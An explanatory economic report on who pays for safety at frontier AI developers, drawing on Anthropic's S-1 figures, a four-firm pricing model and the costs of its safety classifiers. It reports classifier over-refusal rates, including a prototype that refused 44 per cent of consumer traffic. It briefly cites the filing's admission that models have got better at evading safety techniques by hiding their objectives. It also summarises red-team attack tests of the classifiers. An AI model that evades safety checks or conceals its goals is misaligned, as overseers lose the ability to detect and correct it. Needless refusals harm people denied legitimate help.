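# Who pays for safety and security at frontier AI companies, and whether it matters

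## What it means to ask who pays

Frontier developers are the companies that build AI models at or near the current limit of capability, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They spend money, staff time and compute (the computing power that trains, studies and runs AI models) to prevent those models from causing harm. Thieves might copy a model, customers might use one to plan an attack, or a model might behave in ways nobody intended. The companies compete for customers, capital and researchers, so one that spends much more than the others on protection may fall behind. Economists have a well-developed theory of who bears such costs. Most of it comes from the study of taxes, but it applies to safeguards with little change.

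### Safety, security and the cheque

Safety spending is what a developer spends to stop a model from causing harm, through either misuse or the model's own behaviour. A typical expense is a classifier, a smaller model that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Security spending is meant to stop outsiders or insiders from stealing or tampering with a model and the systems around it. The main thing to protect is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

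Safety and security are different kinds of cost, though a company may well combine them in its accounts. A safety classifier runs on every request, so its cost grows with use, while guards, isolated networks and background checks on staff cost about the same however many requests customers send. They also differ in whom they protect. Security protects the model's weights, a valuable asset that even a company with no interest in public welfare would want to keep from a competitor. A classifier that blocks requests for help with a nerve agent mostly protects people who aren't the company's customers.

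In nearly every case the developer pays the bill, but it may not be the one that ends up worse off because of the cost, which is a question of the cost's incidence. *Cost pass-through* (Williams, Durand and colleagues, 2014), a review for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, illustrates this with a product that sells for £10 and whose unit cost rises by £1. Customers bear the whole increase if the price rises to £11, and sellers bear it through thinner margins if the price stays at £10. The first principle in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2013) is that physical and economic incidence are independent. Whether a tax collector bills the shop or the shopper, the price adjusts so that each ends up in the same position either way.

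### The people who can end up worse off

Investors are the obvious candidates to pay. If an AI company cannot raise its prices, extra spending reduces its profit or increases a loss that shareholders have to cover with new capital. The Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets the flat price per token (a fragment of a word, the unit these companies use to bill software developers) as a sign that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google put adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit. If so, investors are already giving up profit to keep prices low, and safety costs may add to what they give up.

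Customers pay for safety and security through the price they are charged or in kind, through refusals, delays, lost privacy or a weaker product. For example, a biologist whose legitimate question triggers a classifier has paid for that safeguard in kind, even though she isn't billed for it.

When a company funds its AI safety work with the surplus from other products, such as advertising or office software, this is a cross-subsidy, but it is unclear whether the users of those products lose anything. A company that already charges the most profitable price for its office software gains nothing by raising it to cover new costs at its AI laboratory, so the burden may fall on shareholders instead. Taxpayers contribute when a government tests models or gives grants for safety research. They also contribute, less visibly, when a profitable company deducts its safety spending from its taxable income.

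Inside the company, safety research often takes compute from capability research (work that makes models more able). Chips that run safety experiments for a week cannot train the next model that week, so staff put up with slower projects.

When a company does not pay for safety, third parties bear the resulting harm. Harm that falls on people outside a transaction is an externality, and markets underprovide safety partly because the parties to the transaction have little reason to count it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, gives the example of AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product. Companies have even less reason to invest in prevention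 when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Competition is a separate reason that markets underprovide safety. A developer that holds back a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one, and fear of this may lead it to neglect even the harm it does count.

AI researchers discuss much of this as the "safety tax", which is the extra cost of deploying an AI system that acts in line with human values instead of an equivalent system that does not. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), which uses a mathematical model to study competing developers, takes the term from the researcher Paul Christiano. The tax includes lost performance. For example, a self-driving mode that works only on motorways is safer than one that also handles city streets, but less useful. Sometimes the tax is zero. Jensen and colleagues point out that people are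 unlikely to buy an unsafe self-driving car, so a carmaker that skimps on safety loses sales.

### How much of a cost reaches the price

Pass-through is the part of a cost increase that shows up in the price. In a competitive market, where no single seller can influence the price, it depends on two numbers. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers increase the quantity they offer when the price they receive rises by 1 per cent. Then

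pass-through = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

When every seller's unit cost rises by a small amount, the price customers pay rises by ρ times that amount, where ρ is the pass-through. Customers cut their purchases in proportion to ρ × demand elasticity. Sellers absorb the remaining 1 − ρ of the increase and cut what they offer in proportion to (1 − ρ) × supply elasticity. The market clears only if the two cuts are equal, so ρ = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity). In the working version of their article, Weyl and Fabinger (2012) trace this rule to the Victorian engineer Fleeming Jenkin, along with its classic conclusion that the inelastic side of the market, which is less able to change how much it buys or sells, bears the burden. With a supply elasticity of 3 and a demand elasticity of 1, three quarters of the cost reaches customers.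 If sellers cannot change their output at all, none of the cost reaches customers.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides early figures for AI, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers buy access to hundreds of models. It estimates a short-run demand elasticity of about 1.1 for a single provider of an open model, one whose weights anyone can download and serve. OpenRouter's software picks the provider for some requests, partly by price, so the estimate partly reflects an algorithm's choices rather than customers'. Demirer and colleagues expect a substantially smaller elasticity for the market as a whole, because changing provider is easier than giving up AI. That would favour high pass-through of a cost that every provider bears, provided that supply is flexible. But supply may be inelastic too, which would reduce pass-through.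 Service on OpenRouter slows when requests pile up, which suggests that providers have limited capacity, and a provider short of chips can't easily serve more requests.

Frontier developers rarely change a model's list price. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, prices changed in only 0.9 per cent of weekly observations for closed models, whose developers keep control of the weights, against 10.5 per cent for open ones. Anthropic gave Claude 4 Sonnet the same price as its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer with such rigid prices can pass on a new cost only when it prices its next model, or by giving customers less for the same price. The price of a given level of capability has also been falling fast, by a factor of about 1,000 in two years for models of the GPT-4 class. If developers did pass on a cost, prices would probably fall more slowly, which is hard to spot.

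A fixed cost, such as a guarded building, works differently from a cost that grows with sales. Suppose a company has found the price that earns it the most. A new bill of £10 million, the same however much the company sells, lowers its profit by £10 million at every possible price, so the best price doesn't change. Raising it would lose profitable sales, so in the short run the investors pay. According to Simmons & Simmons' *European Commission adopts Passing-on Guidelines*, the Commission's guidelines for courts likewise treat an overcharge on a fixed cost as less likely to be passed on to the buyer's own customers.

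Over longer periods, fixed costs do affect prices. Williams and colleagues describe several ways this happens. A supplier bidding for a long contract includes the cost of machinery it will have to buy, and some firms set their prices to earn a target return on fixed costs. High fixed costs can also deter a firm from expanding or entering the market, which affects prices. Most security spending and most safety research look like fixed costs in this sense, but spending on classifiers and on people who review suspicious requests does not.

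### Four firms and one safeguard

Frontier AI has few sellers, so the rule for competitive markets is only a starting point. Demirer and colleagues found that many categories of use on OpenRouter, including programming and health, were as concentrated as a market with two or three equal-sized firms, though the marketplace as a whole was less concentrated. A market of four equal-sized firms is a tolerable approximation.

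Suppose each of four firms decides how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given (economists call this Cournot competition). The price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 20 to supply. If three firms sell 16 each, or 48 together, the price is 52 minus the fourth firm's output. The fourth firm's margin on each unit is then 32 minus its output, and its profit is largest when it also sells 16. So all four sell 16 at a price of 36, and each earns 16 × 16 = 256. Now suppose a safeguard adds 2 to the cost of each unit.

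| Firms with the safeguard | Price | Profit of each firm with it | Profit of each firm without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | – | 256.0 |
| All four | 37.6 | 243.4 | – |
| One | 36.4 | 207.4 | 269.0 |
| Three | 37.2 | 231.0 | 295.8 |

When all four firms carry the cost, the price rises by 1.6, a pass-through of 80 per cent, and each firm loses about 5 per cent of its profit. Customers lose 101 in total, about twice the firms' combined loss of 51. Together, these losses exceed the 125 that the firms spend on the safeguard, because some sales that were worth making no longer happen.

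A firm that adopts the safeguard alone does much worse. The price rises by only 0.4, because its three rivals have no new cost to recover, and the firm sells 14.4 units at a thinner margin. It spends 29 on the safeguard, and its profit falls by 49, or 19 per cent. Its rivals gain 39 between them.

In markets of this kind, according to Williams and colleagues, the pass-through of a cost that only one company bears equals the pass-through of an industry-wide cost divided by the number of firms. Here that is 80 per cent divided by four, or 20 per cent. With demand and costs as simple as these, the formula in Weyl and Fabinger gives an industry-wide pass-through of n/(n + 1) for n firms, so more competition widens the gap between the two rates. Twenty firms would pass on 95 per cent of a common cost, while a careful firm among them could pass on less than 5 per cent of a cost it bore alone.

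A fixed cost of 30 per firm, about what the safeguard costs each of them, would leave the price at 36 and reduce the profit of any firm that paid it by 12 per cent, whether or not its rivals paid. Investors would therefore prefer a cost per use if the whole industry has to bear it, and a fixed cost if their company has to act alone.

Evidence from other industries supports the direction of these results better than their sizes. Muehlegger and Sweeney (2022), in *Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks*, used the American fracking boom to separate cost changes at single oil refiners from regional and industry-wide ones, and found pass-through ranging from near zero to full. Williams and colleagues cite several studies in which firms pass on more of a common cost than of their own. The size of the difference varies between studies, and industry-wide rates range from 20 per cent to well over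 100. In the example, pass-through of a common cost is lower when there are fewer firms, but *Cost-Price Relationships in a Concentrated Economy*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reports larger pass-through in more concentrated industries, and a smaller squeeze on the margins of industry leaders than on those of smaller companies. If frontier AI resembles those industries, customers bear more of a common cost than the example suggests and the leading developers bear less.

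### When a measure might last

A measure is durable if a company keeps it when money is tight or when rivals do without it. One hypothesis, based on the four firms, is that a measure lasts longer when the whole industry bears its cost, when it costs little per use, or when the people who pay for it value it.

An industry-wide cost took 5 per cent of a firm's profit, while a cost borne by one firm alone took 19 per cent. The loss is roughly proportional to the cost, so a safeguard that costs 0.2 per unit instead of 2 takes only 2 per cent from a firm that adopts it alone. Profit also depends on how customers view the safeguard. If they value a safeguard that costs 2 per unit at 2, they will pay 2 more for the product, and the firm's profit returns to 256. If they value it at 3, profit rises to 282, which is more than the firm earned before adopting it. If refusals or delays annoy them as much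 as a price rise of 1 would, the safeguard has the same effect as a cost of 3, and profit falls by 28 per cent.

Some customers seem to pay for more than capability. In December 2025 open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with the same test scores, yet they handled only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues suggest brand reputation, privacy and customer support as possible reasons, along with differences in capability that the tests miss. Their data do not isolate the effect of safety, and customers have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers.

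The last row of the table is a problem for the hypothesis. When all four firms have the safeguard, a firm that quietly drops it goes from 243.4 to 295.8, a gain of 22 per cent, which is almost exactly what the lone careful firm would gain by dropping it. Sharing a cost across the industry makes it easier to bear but does nothing to reduce the temptation to avoid it, so firms could abandon a common measure one by one if it depends on goodwill. Bengio and colleagues note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence of how well these work in the long term is limited.

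A rival view is that it hardly matters who pays. Companies keep a safeguard because a law requires it, because their leaders believe in it, or because they fear an accident. Fear alone could be enough. If the profits in the example are yearly and an accident would destroy ten years of them, the lone firm's safeguard, which costs it 49 a year in profit, would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of an accident by about two percentage points. But how much a company has to fear depends partly on the courts, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with harms from AI. Victims can already seek compensation, but they may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and the developer shares responsibility with companies that build on its model and people who use it.

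Laws are hard to use as evidence for either view over the other, because a law that binds every developer also makes the cost industry-wide. Voluntary measures are more informative. It would count against the hypothesis if one company kept an expensive safeguard for years without legal requirements or customer demand, or if companies dropped a cheap safeguard that all of them had adopted and customers liked.

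## Anthropic's accounts: safety paid for by investors, research and refused business

Anthropic is a natural first test because it presents itself as a company that puts safety first and recently had to disclose its finances. On 26 October 2026 it filed a registration statement, or S-1, which American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the fullest public view of the finances of a company that does little besides frontier AI. Estimating Anthropic's safety spending also requires a measurement that the company published separately in September, and the estimate is rough.

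### Money in the bank

Kai Williams (2026), who read the full S-1 filing, reports in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Anthropic also made its first operating profit in the second quarter. *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a summary of the filing written by ChatGPT-6, puts this profit at $974 million, or 8 per cent of revenue. Press reports put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent for that quarter. The 45 per cent growth in revenue from the second quarter to the third was considered a disappointment after revenue had more than doubled the quarter before.

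Investors have supplied far more money than Anthropic has used. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. When Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion funding round in May, it listed safety research first among the expected uses, before more compute and new products, but gave no breakdown. Its IPO in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

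So much of this money is unspent that investors' cash has paid for little of the safety work. Customers' payments now cover the running costs, and Mowshowitz puts the company's cash flow in the first half of 2026 at plus $3.9 billion. Shareholders may still bear the cost of safety work through lower profit.

The company's $131 billion in cash would cover between a sixth and a quarter of its planned spending. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the lower figure, while Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Customers have made no matching promise and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Kai Williams estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup what it has agreed to spend. If growth falls well short of that,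 money will be tight even though Anthropic now has more cash than almost any other company.

### One pool of chips

Anthropic spends nearly half its revenue on compute, which is where safety research competes most directly with the rest of the business. The company's compute bill for the second quarter of 2026 was $5.56 billion, four times the $1.39 billion it spent in the same quarter of 2025. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University who draws on the filing, gives a doubling time of about six months, consistent with these figures.

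In the filing, Anthropic calls this compute "a single, fungible pool", which it can divide among customers, its own staff, research and the building of new models. The same chip can run a safety experiment one day and answer customers' questions the next. Anthropic also says that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available, so a safety experiment usually leaves less for other uses. If the chips would otherwise be idle, the experiment costs close to nothing.

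Gan estimates that serving paying customers took at most 38 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 per cent in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 73 per cent in the latter period, went on research and training, Anthropic's own use of its models, and presumably serving Claude's free users.

### What 6 per cent comes to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading AI developers to coordinate a slowdown. Days later the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which presents three measurements that outsiders could use to follow the pace of development. One is how a developer divides its compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose this measurement because compute shows where a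 developer is putting its effort and is among the easiest inputs to verify.

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research and development compute. The estimate relies on best-effort labels and covers a single week, 13 to 20 July. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because it leaves out work that makes models both safer and more capable, and the compute that runs safety classifiers. The company adds that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute is a poor guide to the share of effort.

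Two outlets interpret a second figure from the same post, 12 per cent, differently. IT之家 reads it as safety's share of the compute used for research by AI systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reads it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, which would not be a measure of safety work.

Combining the 6 per cent with the accounts gives an order of magnitude in dollars. Take compute expense in the second quarter of 2026, in billions, multiply by the share that didn't go to paying customers, and multiply again by safety's share of research:

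5.56 × 0.73 × 0.06 ≈ 0.24

That is about $240 million a quarter, or 2 per cent of the quarter's revenue and about 25 per cent of its operating profit. According to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity in SpaceX's data centres. Anthropic's safety research for a quarter would cost about as much as six days of that capacity.

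The weakest number in the calculation is the 73 per cent. It is a minimum for all compute not used to serve paying customers, which includes compute for free users and for staff who use Claude for office work. If research used only half of all compute, the answer would fall to $170 million. The 6 per cent, however, could be too low. If including dual-purpose work and the classifiers doubled safety's share, the answer would rise to $490 million, or about 4 per cent of revenue. One week in July may also not resemble the spring quarter that the accounts cover, particularly if a large training run was under way.

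The sum also covers only compute. It omits the salaries of safety researchers, which could easily be the larger expense in a field that needs relatively few chips, and it omits security spending. It also omits the revenue lost when testing delays a release, which may matter more than either but isn't recorded as safety spending because the company never receives a bill for it. Anthropic took in about $890 million a week in the second quarter. If a new model would raise sales by 10 per cent, each extra week of testing before its release would cost about $89 million in revenue, and three weeks would cost more than the quarter's safety compute.

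Anthropic's published research is another rough measure of its safety effort. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found a robust downward trend in the safety share of that research, but notes that the rest of the company may just be publishing more. The trend does not imply that the safety budget fell, because when a compute bill quadruples in a year, spending a constant share of it on safety research means spending four times as many dollars.

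### Who goes without

If Anthropic doubled its safety research compute, from 6 to 12 per cent of research compute, the accounting cost would rise by $240 million a quarter. The chips could come from three places, with very different consequences.

| Source of the extra compute | Rough cost | Who bears it first |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | $0.24 billion a quarter, a quarter of operating profit | Shareholders |
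| Capacity for paying customers | Up to $1.9 billion of sales a quarter | Rationed customers and shareholders |
| Capability research | Capability progress about 3 per cent slower | Research staff, and later customers |

When Anthropic buys new chips for safety work, its shareholders pay in the short run, because the chips are a fixed cost. But Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, well before it needs the chips. Its supply is therefore roughly fixed for the next few months, and using more compute for safety leaves less for other uses.

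Taking the compute from customers would cost Anthropic far more than it paid for that compute. Paying customers used at most $1.5 billion of compute in the second quarter and brought in $11.6 billion, so each dollar of compute that served them earned at least $7.70. At that rate, withdrawing $240 million of it would lose $1.9 billion in sales. The real loss would be smaller, because Anthropic would turn away its least valuable business first. Since frontier developers rarely change their list prices, customers would probably face tighter usage limits or slower answers instead of a higher price, and some would switch to a rival.

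The loss to capability research is harder to see. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling the safety share leaves capability research with 88 per cent of research compute instead of 94. With the same staff, progress slows to (88/94)^0.45, or about 97 per cent, of its previous speed. Over a year, this would put Anthropic roughly eleven days behind. The delay would be shorter if safety research also helps capability, which this calculation assumes it does not.

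Eleven days can matter because customers in this market react quickly to the quality of models. Mowshowitz attributes the weak third quarter partly to Anthropic's models comparing less well with OpenAI's, along with customers' unease about data retention for Anthropic's Fable model and a possible seasonal dip. A company that has just lost ground to a competitor may be reluctant to lose more.

When safety work needs chips, they probably come from capability research in most cases. Paying customers' share of the compute bill seems to have shrunk as the bill grew, so Anthropic has evidently been willing to hold back sales to do research. It would be odd if it then took chips for safety from research rather than from customers. Gan, whose model compares the two as sources of safety compute, also finds research the cheaper source on Anthropic's accounts. But these are inferences, because Anthropic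 hasn't described how it settles a dispute over chips between a safety team and a team training the next model.

A slump in demand would change who pays for safety. If customers left, Anthropic would still owe rent on much of its compute, and some of the chips would sit idle. Using them for safety experiments would cost the company almost nothing extra. Salaries and security would be more exposed to cuts because they take cash. The experiments would be protected only as long as the leases lasted. Either side can end the SpaceX agreement with 90 days' notice, and a company short of money would look for contracts it could cancel like that.

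### Business turned away

Some safety costs are forgone sales, which are not recorded as expenses. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies, including their subsidiaries abroad, mainly citing national security. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the ban would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. If that means $100 million to $300 million, Anthropic gave up the equivalent of 2 to 7 per cent of its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, which would be a larger share than the 2 per cent it later spent on compute for safety research.

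The sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks, for two reasons. When demand exceeds capacity, a company that refuses one customer can sell the same compute to another, and loses only the difference between what the two would have paid. The ban also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, because a Chinese AI developer with access to Claude can use Claude's answers to train a competing model.

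The dispute with the Pentagon is a better test of willingness to pay, because the customer was powerful and could retaliate. The American government wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because this would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he had ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and argued that its safeguards let a private firm dictate how the government uses data.

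Anthropic sued, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes where the case stood in late October. A federal district court largely sided with the company in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

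Anthropic directly loses the government's own business, but the indirect loss could be larger, because private companies may hesitate to rely on a supplier that their government has labelled a risk. Anthropic warns investors that customers could delay or cancel purchases or demand extra contractual protection, and that its reputation could suffer however the courts decide. Yet revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation. The company could therefore afford the refusal, though it may still have been expensive, since revenue might have grown faster without it. The refusal may even have attracted some customers and, as SAN suggests, investors.

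Neither a legal requirement nor customer demand explains this safeguard. The customer in question wanted the opposite, and the government did what it could to make the limits expensive. Anthropic alone bore the cost of the designation, which made that cost hard to pass on. By October it had still kept the limits for eight months. This is evidence that leaders' convictions can sustain a measure regardless of who pays for it, but the evidence is limited because Anthropic was growing very fast in those months, which made it easier to act on convictions.

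### What shareholders can do about it

Anthropic's flotation brought in thousands of new owners who may care less about safety than the founders do. The company anticipated this with an unusual structure, which it describes on the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its protections come from several places:

- As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.
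- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board.
- The seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors.

An investment fund that bought a large block of Anthropic's ordinary shares would have no formal power to make the company halve its safety research. The trust chooses most of the directors, and the founders can outvote all other stockholders combined in choosing the rest. The fund could sue, arguing that the directors had neglected its financial interests, but Delaware law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision about how to balance those interests against others.

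Shareholders can still sell, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise capital and to pay staff in shares. It also reduces the founders' wealth. SAN imagined this kind of pressure in June, with analysts judging Anthropic slow and too safe after OpenAI released a stronger model, and earnings calls turning hostile. Anthropic's $131 billion in cash reduces this threat for now, since the company doesn't need investors' support this year. It may need that support later, because it still has hundreds of billions of dollars of compute to pay for.

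The bigger gap is that none of these arrangements requires safety spending, though they all allow it. The founders could still cut it, even where shareholders can't force them to. The duty to balance interests sets no minimum, and under Delaware law only stockholders can sue to enforce it, so people whom a model might harm cannot. The law does require a periodic statement about how the company has served the people it affects, but Chakravorti (2026), a business dean at Tufts University, complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results.

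The trust could in principle insist on more, but Mowshowitz doubts that it will. He says it is a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it. In February 2026, the trust did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its unilateral commitments to pause development. For now, the spending depends largely on the founders' views. Control will shift towards the trust once enough founders leave, so its choice of trustees may matter more in ten years than it does today.

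Investors did not seem to mind having so little control. Two days before trading began, Anthropic expected to sell its shares for between $70 and $78. They closed their first day at just over $97, 17 per cent above the final offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The final offer price was therefore about $83, above the top of the expected range. SAN had hoped the flotation would show whether markets see safety as an asset or a burden, but the share price can't settle that because it also reflects the company's fast growth. Buyers may have liked Anthropic's caution, or they may have expected it to cost them very little.

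### How much the company is willing to pay

Mowshowitz thinks the filing encouraged the second belief. In his reading, Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. It mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the difficulty of controlling advanced AI as an ordinary engineering matter, and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, and Anthropic later holds back a profitable model for a year, shareholders who bought on that understanding will feel misled.

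The filing does discuss danger, though. By Chakravorti's count, risk factors take up 69,800 of its 240,000 words. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan points to a passage where the company admits that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. Anthropic also tells investors on the cover that it must weigh other people's interests against theirs.

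This answers one half of Mowshowitz's complaint better than the other. Long lists of risks are normal in a prospectus, partly because they protect the company from lawsuits by disappointed investors, and a company can describe a danger at length without promising to spend anything on it. Anthropic's conduct is the better reply, particularly the government business it put at risk. Mowshowitz accepts some of this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published a day before his commentary on the filing, credits the company with doing things he appreciates "at substantial cost" and with a relatively strong, though still inadequate, safety culture.

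Chakravorti has a different objection, that the filing counts harm only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. He keeps a register of 103 AI risks, many of which have already harmed people who had no say, and proposes that the company publish a second document about harm to everyone else. The gap between the total harm and Anthropic's share of it is widest for the worst outcomes. Anthropic warns that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic accident. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so victims bear the rest of the loss, or taxpayers do if a government steps in. An owner who thinks only about money would therefore want less spent on preventing a catastrophe than the public would, even after reading every risk factor.

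Slowing down would be the most expensive measure of all, and Anthropic's position on it depends on its rivals. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as ruling out a slower pace of development unless the whole industry joins in. Anthropic tells investors that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to take over the work of improving AI, so by its own account it could lose its business by slowing down alone. The company also plans to admit outside evaluators, which costs a company of its size very little, and to give them access to its internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk teams. Mowshowitz expects it to do this even if its rivals don't.

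## Safeguards that customers pay for: classifiers, restricted access and data retention

Anthropic's estimate that safety takes 6 per cent of its research compute leaves out the classifiers that check customers' requests. If every developer runs classifiers, customers will probably bear much of the cost, because it grows with sales. Safeguards also burden customers in other ways, which have caused far more trouble than the cost of compute. Since June 2026, some Anthropic customers have received answers from a weaker model than the one they chose, waited for access that others already had, or had to let the company keep conversations they wanted deleted.

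### The compute bill

The early classifiers were expensive to run and refused too much. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic trained them on examples that a language model generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The prototype was hard to break but useless as a product, because it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service. A later version, designed to block help with chemical weapons, used smaller classifiers and recalibrated thresholds. It stopped 95 per cent of a set of attempted attacks, while the same model without classifiers stopped 14 per cent.

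That version added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. The researchers estimated this by applying a cost per token to a random sample of real queries, assuming the company would run the classifiers efficiently. They also tested 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users and found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few cases, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry, so it affected chemists and chemistry students more than the average user.

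A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported a much cheaper design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the separate checks on questions and answers with a single classifier that reads each answer together with its question. This made the system harder to fool but 50% more expensive. They then cut the cost by running a cheap check on every exchange and sending only suspicious ones to the expensive classifier.

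In the final version, the first check is a probe, a small calculation on numbers the model already produces as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage.

| Design | Compute (2025-style system = 100) | Queries refused |
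|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both with classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the older classifiers' cost, not of the model's. If the older system added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model, the new one adds about 0.8 per cent. This is close to the roughly 1 per cent that Anthropic calculated for Claude Opus 4 traffic in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Opus is one of the company's larger models, and the same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a small one.

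The fall in refusals is less impressive than the fall in compute. In the table, where both rates are shares of queries, refusals fell by about a third, and the last step made them slightly more common. Anthropic reports a drop of 87 per cent, from 0.38 per cent in 2025 to 0.05 per cent, but the older figure counts extra refusals in a sample of conversations, while the newer one is the share of individual queries that the system flagged during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

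The savings don't seem to have weakened protection. People Anthropic paid to attack the new system found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. One weakness is too few to show how much better the new system is.

### What classifiers add to the price

Suppose serving customers costs a developer 50 cents per dollar of sales. A classifier that raises this cost by 23.7 per cent adds 11.9 cents, and one that raises it by 1 per cent adds half a cent. In the earlier example of four competing firms, a firm passes on 20 per cent of a cost it bears alone and 80 per cent of a cost that all four bear.

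| Classifier overhead | Added cost per dollar of sales | Price rise if one firm bears it | Price rise if all four do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.7% | 11.9 cents | 2.4 cents | 9.5 cents |
| 1% | 0.5 cents | 0.1 cents | 0.4 cents |

With the older classifiers, a developer acting alone would have to absorb 9.5 cents per dollar of sales, almost a fifth of its 50-cent margin, but with the newer ones it would absorb only 0.4 cents, less than 1 per cent of the margin. These numbers are probably too high for Anthropic, whose compute for paying customers cost at most about 13 cents per dollar of sales in the second quarter of 2026. Using that figure would reduce everything in the table by about three quarters.

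Demirer and colleagues estimated a demand elasticity of 1.1, which implies that a firm that raises its price by 2.4 per cent sells about 2.6 per cent fewer tokens. Their preferred estimate comes from comparing day-to-day prices at different companies that host the same open model. They caution that they cannot fully separate the effect of prices on demand from the effect of demand on prices.

Total market demand responds less to price than demand for one firm's product, because customers can change supplier more easily than they can give up AI. In the four-firm example, each firm sells 16 units at a price of 36, for a total of 64. Raising the price by 1 requires total sales to fall by 1 unit, which is 1/64 of the market's sales but 1/16 of a single firm's sales if that firm makes the whole cut. The elasticity is therefore 36/64, or about 0.56, for the market and 36/16, or 2.25, for the single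 firm. A cost that all the firms share can raise prices by more than a cost that falls on one firm, and still lose each firm fewer sales than if it bore the cost alone.

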